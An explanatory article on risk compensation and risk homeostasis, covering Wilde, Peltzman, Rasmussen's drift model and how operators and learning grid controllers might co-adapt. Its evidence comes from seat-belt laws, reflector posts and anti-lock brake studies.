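# Risk compensation and co-adaptation between human operators and adaptive automation

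## What do risk compensation and co-adaptation mean?

Risk compensation is a change in behavior that offsets part or all of the protection a safety measure provides. A driver whose new car stops in a shorter distance may follow the car ahead more closely, and so gain less safety than the engineers expected. Co-adaptation means that two parties change in response to each other over time. Here the parties are a human operator and a learning controller, which is automation that updates its control rule from operating data, including data about its operators.

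A hypothetical control room runs a regional power grid and holds 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity in reserve in case a large power station fails. Over some months, the operator sees the automated controller handle repeated disturbances, and she begins to approve maintenance outages on days when she would once have refused them. The controller is retrained each month on records in which operators seldom intervened when the reserve fell to 900 megawatts, and it begins to schedule closer to that figure. These two modest changes draw on the same reserve.

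That reserve is the room's safety margin, the distance between how people are operating a system and its safety boundary. The safety boundary is the set of conditions beyond which the system fails, an accident becomes likely, or the operators lose control.

### Adaptation, compensation and homeostasis

Three terms for how people respond to safety measures are often used as synonyms, but each makes a stronger claim than the one before. Behavioral adaptation is the broadest. In *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) applies it to every change in behavior that a safety measure triggers, good or bad, while noting that researchers mostly write about the bad ones. For example, a driver who becomes more careful because fastening her seat belt reminds her of crashes has adapted. Risk compensation means that people "use up" the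 extra safety by acting in riskier ways, as Hedlund put it in a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi in 2000. Risk homeostasis, a theory by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, also specifies how much people compensate, holding that they adjust their behavior until their risk returns to a level they accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat returning a house to its set temperature.

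The debate over how much of a safety benefit is lost to changes in behavior is older than the terms. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. Smeed replied in 1949 that drivers would nearly always tend to adjust in this way, but that he saw no reason why this should always cancel the benefit exactly.

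Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, puts all of these positions on one scale:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers calculate by assuming that nobody behaves differently, and f measures the behavioral response. Suppose a guardrail should cut a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10 percent. If f is 0, drivers get the full 10 percent reduction. If f is −0.4, they get 6 percent, and at −1 they get nothing. Below −1 the safety measure does harm, and above 0 it does better than the engineers calculated. The offset, meaning the share of the expected benefit that changed behavior takes away, is f with its sign reversed. Behavioral adaptation can occur with any value of f, while risk compensation requires a negative value and homeostasis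 requires −1 in the long run.

An experiment by Evans and his colleague Herman shows how far apart the last two can be. Drivers waited where two private roads crossed and chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between normal and restricted acceleration. The better acceleration was worth 0.50 seconds of extra margin, and with it the drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They spent 74 percent of the gain and kept the rest, which is heavy compensation and still not homeostasis. (It is also a single maneuver on a closed road, and a measure of margin rather than of crashes.)

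Partial compensation does not require recklessness. Vrolix describes the economist Sam Peltzman's theory that people trade safety against other things they want, such as speed. A safety device reduces the risk of going faster, so they speed up, and they may well end up both faster and safer than before. The theory does not predict how much they will speed up.

Evans disliked the phrase "risk compensation" because it implies that people are managing risk, when all anyone has observed is that they changed their behavior. The objection is fair, but it is much weaker if the phrase describes only the result, that someone added a safety margin and someone used it, whatever their motives. Researchers disagree about how common that result is. Evans judged behavioral responses to be widespread in traffic, whereas Grayson (1996), in *Behavioural adaption*, drew on more than a hundred publications and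 found little evidence that such responses routinely reduce or nullify the effect of safety measures. Neither found that full compensation was the norm.

### Trust and reliance

How much margin an operator gives up to automation depends on her trust in it and, more directly, on her reliance on it. Lee and See (2004) distinguish the two in *Trust in automation*. Trust is the attitude that the automation will do its job in a situation where the operator is vulnerable if it does not. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the automation on or checking it less. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust helps to shape an intention to rely on it, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow.

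Trust does not always determine whether an operator relies on automation. An operator may trust a controller completely and still work by hand, because an emergency leaves no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. She may also rely on automation she doubts if she has too much else to do or little confidence in her own skill. Self-confidence matters a good deal. In one study that Lee and See review, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behavior and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who felt able to manage without it, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

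Reliance also affects trust, because operators learn what a controller can do mostly by letting it run. If they then check it less, they may miss its occasional faults and continue to trust it. This is one way operators become complacent, meaning that they monitor automation less than its actual failure rate warrants. The failure rate matters because checking takes time, so an operator who rarely checks a device that rarely fails may be dividing her attention sensibly.

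Trust can also affect compensation. According to *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance*, a work on driver support, the amount of adaptation depends indirectly on the driver's personality and trust in the system, so it differs between groups of users and can change within one driver over time. However, a controller that learns from operating records has data only on reliance, not on trust. The log entry is the same whether an operator leaves the controller alone because they are satisfied with it or because they are busy.

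### Automation that stays fixed, switches or learns

The word "adaptive" is ambiguous because human-factors researchers were using it before learning controllers were common. In the older sense, adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine according to the state of the person and the situation. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants flew a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine instruments. In one condition, the system handed engine monitoring back to the participants for ten minutes, and afterwards they were substantially better at noticing when the automation failed. The system changed who did the job, but its designers had decided in advance how each side of the job worked and when to switch it between person and machine.

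The rule that a learning controller follows can change during use. Engineers can test for this by giving the automation the same sensor readings and recent operator actions in its first week and again a year later. A learning controller may respond differently the second time. Fixed automation, such as a relay that trips at a set voltage, responds identically, and so does automation that switches by preset rules, because its switching rule has not changed. A controller that engineers trained on data and then froze before installation therefore counts as fixed, however sophisticated it is.

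With fixed or switching automation, a gradual loss of safety margin has to come from the people, from wear, or from changes in the surroundings. An engineer can list everything the machine might do and study how operators get used to it. Co-adaptation begins only when the controller's rule and the operators' behavior are each changing in response to the other.

### Rasmussen's migration model

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave the most influential explanation of why an operator or an automated system would move toward the safety boundary rather than away from it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as a position inside a space with three edges. Past the first edge, the organization fails economically. Past the second, the workload becomes unacceptable. The third is the boundary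 of functionally acceptable performance, which corresponds to the safety boundary.

Within that space people have a lot of freedom. Instructions never settle every detail and local conditions keep changing, so workers try small variations, which Rasmussen likened to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. These variations would have no overall direction on their own, but workers notice which ones take less effort, and managers make sure they notice which ones cost less. These two pressures push work away from the workload and economic boundaries and toward the safety boundary. Rasmussen concluded that work will very likely migrate systematically toward the safety boundary, and that an accident may follow if crossing it is irreversible.

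Layers of protection can hide movement toward the boundary. In a plant with several backups, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so nobody is warned. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on what others have already done to the remaining defenses. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the vessel's design, the harbor, cargo, passengers and schedules had each made decisions that looked economical to them, and none of them could see the whole system. The operator and controller in the power-grid example are in much the same position, because the safe limit for one depends on how much reserve the other has used.

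Under Rasmussen's model, extra margin will probably be short-lived because people adapt up to the new boundary. Safety may worsen if the redesign also makes the loss of control more abrupt or narrows the zone in which people can recover. Safety campaigns counter the cost pressure only while they last. Removing the particular slip that set off an accident will do little, since some other normal variation would have set it off later. Rasmussen put more hope in making the boundary visible and letting people practice near it. He also thought his model explained better than homeostasis why drivers seem to give back their safety gains. In his account, drivers stay close to the edge of control because they can feel how the vehicle responds, and they need no target level of risk.

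The evidence for the model is weaker than its reputation might suggest. Rasmussen relied heavily on investigations of disasters, including Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Organizations that drifted partway toward the boundary and stopped do not prompt such investigations, so these cases can show that migration happens but not how often. The model is also only a diagram, with no units for the distance to the boundary, no speed of travel and no way to compare the strength of the pressures.

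It has proved hard to quantify. Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that many of the most useful signals in software, including effort and remaining margin, are measured as shares of a whole. When one share rises the others must fall, so ordinary monitoring can mistake a harmless trade-off for accumulating risk. The software's components also keep changing, so a monitoring model can become outdated before the rare event it was meant to detect.

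### The question in testable form

Rasmussen's model gives a reason to expect an operator to use up margin. A controller whose training rewards low cost is under one of the same pressures, although it feels no effort. What the model does not settle is whether the two together do anything that they would not do separately. That calls for a comparison of four conditions, shown here with invented figures for the reserve used up after a year:

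| | Controller frozen | Controller learning |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's behavior held constant | 0 MW | 150 MW |
| Operator free to adapt | 100 MW | ? |

If the missing figure is 250 megawatts, the two effects simply add. The pair has used more reserve than either would alone, but co-adaptation has contributed nothing. If the figure is 400, the extra 150 megawatts were used because each side was responding to the other. A figure below 250 would mean that they restrain each other, perhaps because the operator sees the reserve shrinking and restores some of it. The central question is therefore whether the coupled pair uses more margin than the sum of what each would use if the other stayed fixed, or uses the same amount sooner. To test whether it does so sooner, one can choose an amount of reserve used, such as 250 megawatts, and check whether the pair reaches it before the two separate effects,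 added month by month, would have.

Engineers can freeze a controller by stopping its updates, but holding an operator's behavior constant is much harder. Experimenters can script the operator's part in a simulator or bring in new operators before the old ones have time to adjust, but neither is quite the same as using an experienced operator who does not change. Experimenters should also measure safety margins rather than accidents, which are too rare to count in a trial of reasonable length.

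The choice of units also matters, because risk may not rise in proportion to the margin used. Suppose the chance of a blackout doubles with every 100 megawatts taken from the reserve. The operator alone, using 100 megawatts, would double the risk, and the controller alone, using 150, would multiply it by about 2.8. Adding the two increases gives 3.8 times the original risk. But if the pair together used exactly 250 megawatts, so that their uses of the reserve simply added up, the risk would be about 5.7 times the original.

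## Do people keep their risk constant when they are made safer?

Gerald Wilde argued that whole populations do keep their risk constant in the long run. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that people accept, which he called the target level. Most of the evidence is against him, although there is good evidence that people sometimes offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk.

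### Wilde's feedback loop

Four expectations determine people's target level of risk: the benefits of risky behavior, such as the time a driver saves by speeding; its drawbacks, such as fines and repairs; the benefits of safe behavior, such as a lower insurance premium; and its drawbacks, such as an uncomfortable seat belt. In Wilde's account in the ILO Encyclopaedia, people settle on the level of risk at which they expect to get the most overall from their driving. They accept some danger in order to get about, even if they don't enjoy it.

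A driver then compares the risk she senses with the amount she will accept, which is her target. If the two differ, she changes her speed or pays more or less attention. Everyone's adjustments over a year add up to the accident toll, which affects how dangerous the roads seem to the survivors, often after a delay. Skill and engineering can change how much the accident rate fluctuates, but not its long-run average. Only a new target changes that average, which is why Wilde preferred rewards for accident-free driving to safer equipment.

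Wilde expected some of the adjustment to happen outside of how people drive. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, distinguish three routes in his model: people can drive differently, switch to another means of transport, or stay at home. Wilde's example of a cigarette that is half as deadly extends the adjustment to other habits. Smokers would smoke twice as many and fewer people would quit, so deaths from smoking would rise, and people would then cut down on other unhealthy habits to compensate. This makes the theory hard to test with any one kind of accident, since people could compensate in almost any part of their lives.

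### Peltzman's version and the arithmetic of offset

Peltzman reached a similar conclusion in 1975 without assuming a target level of risk. In the 1960s American regulators began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices. According to Vrolix, Peltzman projected the death rate from the years before regulation, allowing for factors such as alcohol, speed and income, and compared it with the actual rate. He found that the offset was virtually complete, with fewer deaths among car occupants but more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

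Peltzman's theory, unlike Wilde's, could have survived a smaller offset. The difference between a partial and a complete one is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a device cuts crashes by 20 percent if nobody changes their behavior, and drivers respond in ways that raise their risk by 10 percent. Crashes fall to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of their old level. The gain is 12 percent instead of 20, so the offset is 8/20, or 40 percent. To cancel the benefit entirely, drivers would have to raise their risk by 25 percent, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, if the device cuts crashes by a fraction e and behavior raises risk by a fraction b, then

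offset = b(1 − e) / e

and the offset is complete when b = e / (1 − e). The same change in behavior therefore does far more damage to a weak device than to a strong one:

| Cut in crashes if behavior stays the same | Result if behavior raises risk by 10% | Offset | Rise in risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% more crashes | 190% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 12% fewer crashes | 40% | 25% |
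| 50% | 45% fewer crashes | 10% | 100% |

It also matters who bears the extra risk. According to estimates collected by Vrolix, a seat belt reduces a front-seat occupant's chance of being killed by 40 to 50 percent. If the reduction is 45 percent, belted drivers would need to have about 82 percent more crashes to cancel their own benefit. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they would face the full effect of any increase in crashes. Researchers who suspect compensation therefore look closely at deaths among people outside the car.

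### What happened on the roads

Peltzman's result did not hold up well. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted it with several studies that had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering benefit was much larger. In his Science Serving Society chapter, Leonard Evans objected that drivers could hardly notice most of the new standards, so they had little to react to.

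Supporters of homeostasis often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, but it is weak evidence that people keep to a fixed target level of risk. Deaths and injuries per head fell sharply at once, and accident rates returned to their previous levels within a year. Wilde is probably right that drivers thought the roads had become more dangerous, took more care, and relaxed when they learned otherwise. As Hoyes and colleagues note, neither side of the road is intrinsically more dangerous, and the case is relevant only because driving felt riskier. Once the alarm had passed, nothing lasting had changed, so almost any theory of driving would predict a return to the old accident rate.

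A Finnish study of roadside reflector posts comes closer to a real test, because the posts stayed in place. Researchers chose road sections at random, installed posts along 548 kilometers of them, and compared these with 586 kilometers that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and Wilde reports in the ILO Encyclopaedia that there was no sign of a lower accident rate per kilometer. (He also cites German taxis with anti-lock brakes, which had no fewer accidents than taxis without them.) Either the faster driving cancelled the whole safety benefit of the posts, or the posts had little benefit to begin with. In both cases, the study covers only one safety measure, while homeostasis is a claim about all of them.

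Seat-belt laws are more informative, since they change the protection of many people quickly. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed drivers before and after a new law in Newfoundland, where belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent. For comparison, they observed drivers in Nova Scotia, where the law did not apply and belt use did not change. They compared speeds, following distances, the gaps drivers accepted when turning, and responses to yellow lights. The only difference they found between the provinces was that Newfoundland drivers had become relatively slower on four-lane expressways.

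If belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, that increase in use should have lowered the average driver's risk by about 30 percent. To compensate completely, people would have had to drive about 42 percent more dangerously. A change that large would probably have shown up in at least one of the study's measurements, but a small one might not have shown up in any.

Some drivers do seem to take more risks when they wear a seat belt. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who did not usually wear belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later than they had without a belt. But Evans cites a test-track study in which putting a belt on or taking it off had no systematic effect on speed. He judged that drivers' response to belt laws could make the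 benefit anywhere from 10 percent smaller to 20 percent larger than expected.

Early studies of death statistics had mixed results. William Evans and John Graham, whose 1991 analysis Vrolix summarizes, studied fifty American states from 1975 to 1987. They estimated that belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, they found 8.7 percent more pedestrian deaths and 14.3 percent more cyclist deaths. Even at face value, these increases are far too small to cancel out the lives saved. In a country where roughly 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other road users die each year, an 8 percent drop in occupant deaths would save about 2,800 lives, while a 14.3 percent rise in other deaths would add about 700.

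Those increases may not be due to belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used records of actual belt use in the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In a simple comparison between states, higher belt use went with more deaths among pedestrians and other nonoccupants, as Peltzman would predict, but also with more deaths among car occupants. This pattern could arise because people buckle up more where roads are dangerous. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They found that a 10 percent increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 1.3 percent and had no significant effect on nonoccupant deaths.

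The finding of "no significant effect" is compatible with anything from nearly 3 percent fewer nonoccupant deaths to about 2 percent more, given the estimate's margin of error. By contrast, when they looked at the laws directly, without belt use, strict enforcement was associated with 8 to 9 percent more nonoccupant deaths. This association disappeared in another version of the model, and they left it unexplained.

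Cohen and Einav's work also shows that a smaller benefit than expected can easily be mistaken for risk compensation. The federal government expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent, but Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If riskier driving explained the gap, it would be offsetting 46 to 73 percent of the expected benefit. They instead attributed the gap to the government's calculation, which relied on the rate of belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than the rate observed at the roadside.

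### A target nobody has measured

Over longer periods, the risk per mile has not stayed constant. Evans calculated that American road deaths per unit of distance were more than 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988, and more than 800 percent higher on one class of rural road than on urban Interstates. Wilde replies that his theory concerns risk per hour on the road or per head of population, not risk per mile. If safer roads let people travel faster and farther, deaths per mile can fall without a fall in deaths per hour or per head.

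That is a fair point about what to count, but it does not make the theory right. Average speeds would have had to rise about tenfold since 1921 to keep deaths per hour constant. Wilde's account in the ILO Encyclopaedia also applies the theory to both deaths per hour and deaths per head, which cannot both stay constant if people spend more hours driving. He wrote there that deaths per head had shown no downward trend over the century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. In the United States they later fell, and by 2012 they were less than half their level when regulation began in the 1960s.

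When accidents fall, Wilde could answer that the target level of risk fell too, and his critics object to this most. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, explains that this reasoning is circular because any drop in accidents is taken to mean that the target changed. Evans accused believers of inventing an explanation for every piece of contrary evidence and compared the theory to the idea that the earth is flat. Believers can also say that the feedback may not have had time to work, or that people may be consistently misjudging the danger, which Wilde accepts as the one case in which actual risk can stay away from the target. Each of these explanations could be true in a given case, but the problem is that someone can always propose one after seeing the figures.

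The charge is a little unfair, because the four costs and benefits make the theory partly testable. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde presented evidence from seven countries that road deaths per head rise and fall with the economy. He attributed this to people accepting more risk when they benefit more from driving. He also cited a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety programs, in which incentives and recognition generally did better than engineering improvements. Cohen and Einav similarly found that occupant deaths per mile were lower when unemployment was higher, even after they allowed for traffic density. They suggested that people drive faster in a boom because their time is worth more.

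But this supports the theory's claim that incentives affect how much risk people take, which few people dispute and Peltzman would accept. The disputed claim is that engineering has no lasting effect. Testing it would require measuring people's target level of risk before and after a safety measure is introduced, and Vrolix notes that Wilde's theory does not specify how to do this.

In a more modest version of the theory, people hold constant only the risk they perceive. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) defines homeostasis this way and separates it from the question of whether behavior offsets a real reduction in danger. In that research, people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but compensation was at best partial. Evans allowed that a belted driver on a modern freeway might feel about as safe as a driver on a country road did in 1920. That could well be true,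 but an engineer could infer almost nothing about the accident rate from it.

### An experiment on overtaking

In a driving simulator, experimenters can control the danger and count the collisions. Hoyes and colleagues had seventy people, half aged 18 to 30 and half aged 45 to 60, drive in a simulator under two conditions. The cars ahead traveled at 20 to 30 miles per hour in the first condition and 30 to 40 in the second. Oncoming traffic kept the same speed in both, so drivers had less time to overtake in the second. If they had driven the same way in both conditions, they should have hit more cars in the second.

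They hit significantly fewer. They also made fewer risky overtakes, in which they pulled out with an oncoming car in view. Hoyes and colleagues called this the clearest support so far for risk homeostasis and concluded that the drivers had overcompensated for the added danger.

The result is certainly evidence that people adjust, but the drivers' risk fell when the danger rose, so it did not stay constant. They also drove faster and followed the car ahead more closely in the riskier condition, which is the opposite of compensation. The researchers attributed the closer following to drivers being unable to overtake. One might also doubt that this condition was more dangerous, because a faster car in front gives a driver less reason to pass. The researchers replied that two people in a pilot study had found it more hazardous, and the total number of overtakes did not differ significantly. They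 also acknowledged the larger problem that Wilde allows people's first adjustments to be too big, too small or exactly right, so any short-term result would have fitted his theory.

The drivers adjusted within the ten minutes that each condition lasted, whereas Wilde's examples from real roads unfold over months or years. Either they saw at once that overtaking had become harder, or they learned it quickly from collisions and near misses, which most drivers experience very rarely on real roads.

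### When people compensate

People do not keep their risk constant, but they do compensate for some safety measures, and it would be useful to know in advance which ones. Hedlund proposed four conditions for compensation in 2000, which Vrolix also describes. People are unlikely to compensate unless they notice the measure. It must also affect them, by making the task physically easier or making them feel safer. They need a motive, such as saving time. They must also be free to act differently, as drivers usually are, because police enforce most traffic laws loosely.

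The first two conditions fit the road evidence well. Evans compared the expected and actual results of 24 changes to cars, roads and laws. He knew of no measurable response to a change that was invisible to road users, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors. Drivers responded to changes they could feel through the car. In Sweden, drivers with studded tires took a curve faster than those without, though they still kept a larger margin against skidding. Drivers responded little to measures that matter only in a crash. This would explain why belts and brakes seem to have such different effects, because a driver feels the brakes on every trip but may never be in a crash where the belt makes a difference.

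A safety measure can also make people feel safer than they are. Evans reports a five-year study in which cars struck about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing, at painted crosswalks as at unpainted ones. Apparently the paint made pedestrians feel safer but did not make drivers more careful.

One laboratory result does not fit easily with the idea that people must notice protection before they take more risks. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on tests of risk taking, even though the researchers had introduced the helmet only as part of the eye tracker and it could not have made the tests safer. It is uncertain how far this carries over to the street. Studies of actual cyclists disagree,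 and *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites one in which men rode significantly faster with a helmet and women did not.

Motive is the condition most open to abuse, because anyone can claim after the fact that drivers had one, just as anyone can claim that their target level of risk changed. Freedom to act is easier to establish beforehand and easier to restrict. The Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala, whose work Evans reviews, argued that drivers take a bend at a speed that seems to them to carry no risk. Each time they get round safely, they gain confidence in that speed and are inclined to go a little faster. They cannot find the real limit by trial and error because the errors are too dangerous, so Summala recommended enforced speed limits to stop speeds from creeping up.

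## What did anti-lock brakes do to driving and to crashes?

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. They performed very well on test tracks. On American roads, some kinds of crash became less common, but more cars ran off the road, and the number of fatal crashes hardly changed. Risk compensation is one possible reason. Researchers have measured changes in driving consistent with it, but they disagree about how much of the crash record those changes explain.

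### What engineers expected

A driver who brakes hard in an emergency often locks the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however she turns the steering wheel, and if the rear wheels lock, it may spin. An anti-lock system detects when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. The driver only has to keep her foot on the brake, and she can still steer.

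Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, describe track tests that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, ran between 1988 and 1991. No vehicle swung sideways in 494 straight-line emergency stops with the anti-lock system on. With it off, vehicles swung sideways in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. The system helped less with stopping distance, which was typically 14 percent shorter on wet pavement and 5 percent shorter on dry concrete. On gravel it was 28 percent longer, because wheels that lock without the system pile up stones in front of them, which helps slow the car.

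*Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites a German engineer who concluded that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car would cut serious accidents by 10 to 15 percent. Such forecasts assumed that drivers would keep their old speeds and following distances.

That assumption was risky because anti-lock brakes shortened stops on dry roads so little that drivers could easily use up the gain. Suppose a car needs 40 meters to stop from 90 kilometers per hour. A 5 percent improvement saves two meters, which the car covers in less than a tenth of a second at that speed. A driver who followed the car ahead a tenth of a second more closely would lose the whole gain.

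### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, used anti-lock brakes to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implies that the brakes should bring no lasting drop in accidents. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment, which is rare in road research, makes it unlikely that any difference between the groups arose because different kinds of drivers chose different cars.

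The taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often overall as those without, and if anything slightly more often. But according to Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, the two groups had different types of crashes, and the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. He therefore thought that the brakes had reduced the total harm.

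In 1985 and 1986 the Munich researchers recorded acceleration and studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. These two look more like complacency than a deliberate trade of safety for speed, although here the driver is relying on a brake rather than monitoring an automated controller.

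The trial is good evidence that the brakes did not reduce crashes by much, but weaker evidence that compensation was the reason. The researchers studied behavior two years after the accident records ended, so they could not match individual drivers' behavior to the crashes in those records. The brakes may also have had only a small effect on total crashes to begin with. Evans estimated from American police data that the brakes cut crashes on wet roads by about 10 percent. If a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads and the brakes make no difference on dry ones, the total falls by 2 percent, which would be very hard to detect in one city's taxis.

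For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg, Fosser and Saetermo (1997) filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front at significantly shorter time gaps. They did not go faster, but traffic was dense, so drivers may not have been able to choose their speed. Their drivers also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, though these differences could have come from the drivers' backgrounds or other features of the cars.

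The researchers had expected drivers to compensate more for anti-lock brakes, which help prevent accidents, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. The distances drivers kept from the vehicle ahead matched this expectation. The result also fits Hedlund's condition that people must notice a safety measure before they compensate for it. However, the drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, and people who like to follow closely may have preferred cars with better brakes.

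### Drivers who chose their own cars

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, combined a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that period, 270 drivers switched to a car with anti-lock brakes and 271 to a car with an airbag. The study modeled drivers' choice of each device jointly with their crashes, to avoid mistaking the caution of the buyers for an effect of the device. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers were trading the added safety for faster trips.

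The data can't really support that conclusion, because the sample contained only 16 accidents in which someone was visibly injured or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the risk of such an accident by about 20 percent, but the margin of error runs from a cut of roughly 70 percent to an increase of roughly 30 percent. Winston and colleagues inferred considerable offset because they compared this estimate with an engineering prediction of up to 40 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the engineers' prediction as 20 percent for injuries and up to 40 percent for deaths, and there is no offset if the estimate is compared with the prediction for injuries.

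The estimated effect of anti-lock brakes on collisions had a standard error about three times as large as the estimate itself. The researchers also had no measure of how people drove. They inferred that drivers had changed their behavior because the expected safety benefit did not appear, but, as with seat belts, the forecast of that benefit may have been too high.

### What the crash records show

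Insurers were among the first to notice that anti-lock brakes had not measurably reduced claims. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a US insurance-industry body, compared 1991 cars without anti-lock brakes with the 1992 versions of the same models, which had them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, both groups had about 8 claims per 100 vehicles, and the average claim was $2,215 for the older cars and $2,293 for the newer ones. Neither the frequency nor the size of claims differed significantly, even in northern states in winter.

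But a total can stay the same while its parts change a great deal. To check for this, NHTSA's researchers compared crashes that anti-lock brakes might affect with crashes they probably would not. In fatal-crash data from 1989 to 1993, cars without the brakes ran off the road 431 times and were in 1,021 collisions with other vehicles on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. For the same models with the brakes, the figures were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. Relative to those collisions, running off the road was 28 percent more common in the cars with anti-lock brakes.

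Kahane and Dang repeated the exercise with data from 1995 to 2007. Their results for passenger cars are on the right:

| Type of fatal crash | 1989–93 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | +28% | +9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −27% | −13% |
| Hitting another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road | −24% | −12% |
| All fatal crashes | about 0 | −1% (not significant) |

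The categories and comparison groups differ somewhat between the two periods. Over the later period, anti-lock brakes reduced all police-reported crashes by 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks and vans, a better record than for fatal crashes alone. This lasting benefit counts against the prediction that drivers would eventually cancel it.

Anti-lock brakes also affect other drivers. Evans found that on wet roads a car with anti-lock brakes was about 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead and about 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops shorter leaves less room for a following car that can't, so the increase in cars hit from behind doesn't require any change in the front driver's behavior. This increase complicates the later government figures from Kahane and Dang, whose comparison group for fatal crashes included cars hit from behind. If the brakes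 made those crashes more common on wet roads, the brakes would look better there than they were, and the true rise in cars running off wet roads would be larger than the 34 percent they reported.

### Why did more cars run off the road?

The most obvious sign of compensation would be higher speeds, and drivers do speed up on test tracks. In an experiment by Smiley and Rochford, people who had practiced hard braking with anti-lock brakes drove faster than people with standard brakes, but those who had only heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster. Issues in Science and Technology describes track drivers who, after practicing on wet surfaces, drove only slightly faster than before, but fast enough that their emergency stopping distance was the same as with standard brakes.

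The evidence that anti-lock brakes led to higher speeds on real roads is weak. When Evans asked several hundred people whether the brakes had changed their driving, many said they sometimes drove faster because of them, and none was confident of ever having driven slower. He concluded that average speeds must have risen at least a little. In Oregon, owners of cars with anti-lock brakes had 18 percent more speeding convictions, relative to other driving offenses, than owners of the previous year's models without them. Evans warned against giving this comparison much weight, because people may drive newer cars differently whatever brakes they have.

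His caution was justified. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four Ohio highways and used license plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Vehicles with anti-lock brakes averaged 69.9 miles per hour and those without averaged 69.5, a difference that was not significant after adjusting for site, road surface and vehicle age. Age mattered more, as vehicles from 1995 or later went about 1 mile per hour faster than older ones.

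Even if the 0.4 miles per hour were real, a 0.6 percent increase in speed could explain very little. If the risk of a fatal crash rose with the fourth power of speed, it would add about 2 percent to fatal crashes, not 28 percent. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that the increase in single-vehicle crashes was not due to average drivers adapting to their brakes.

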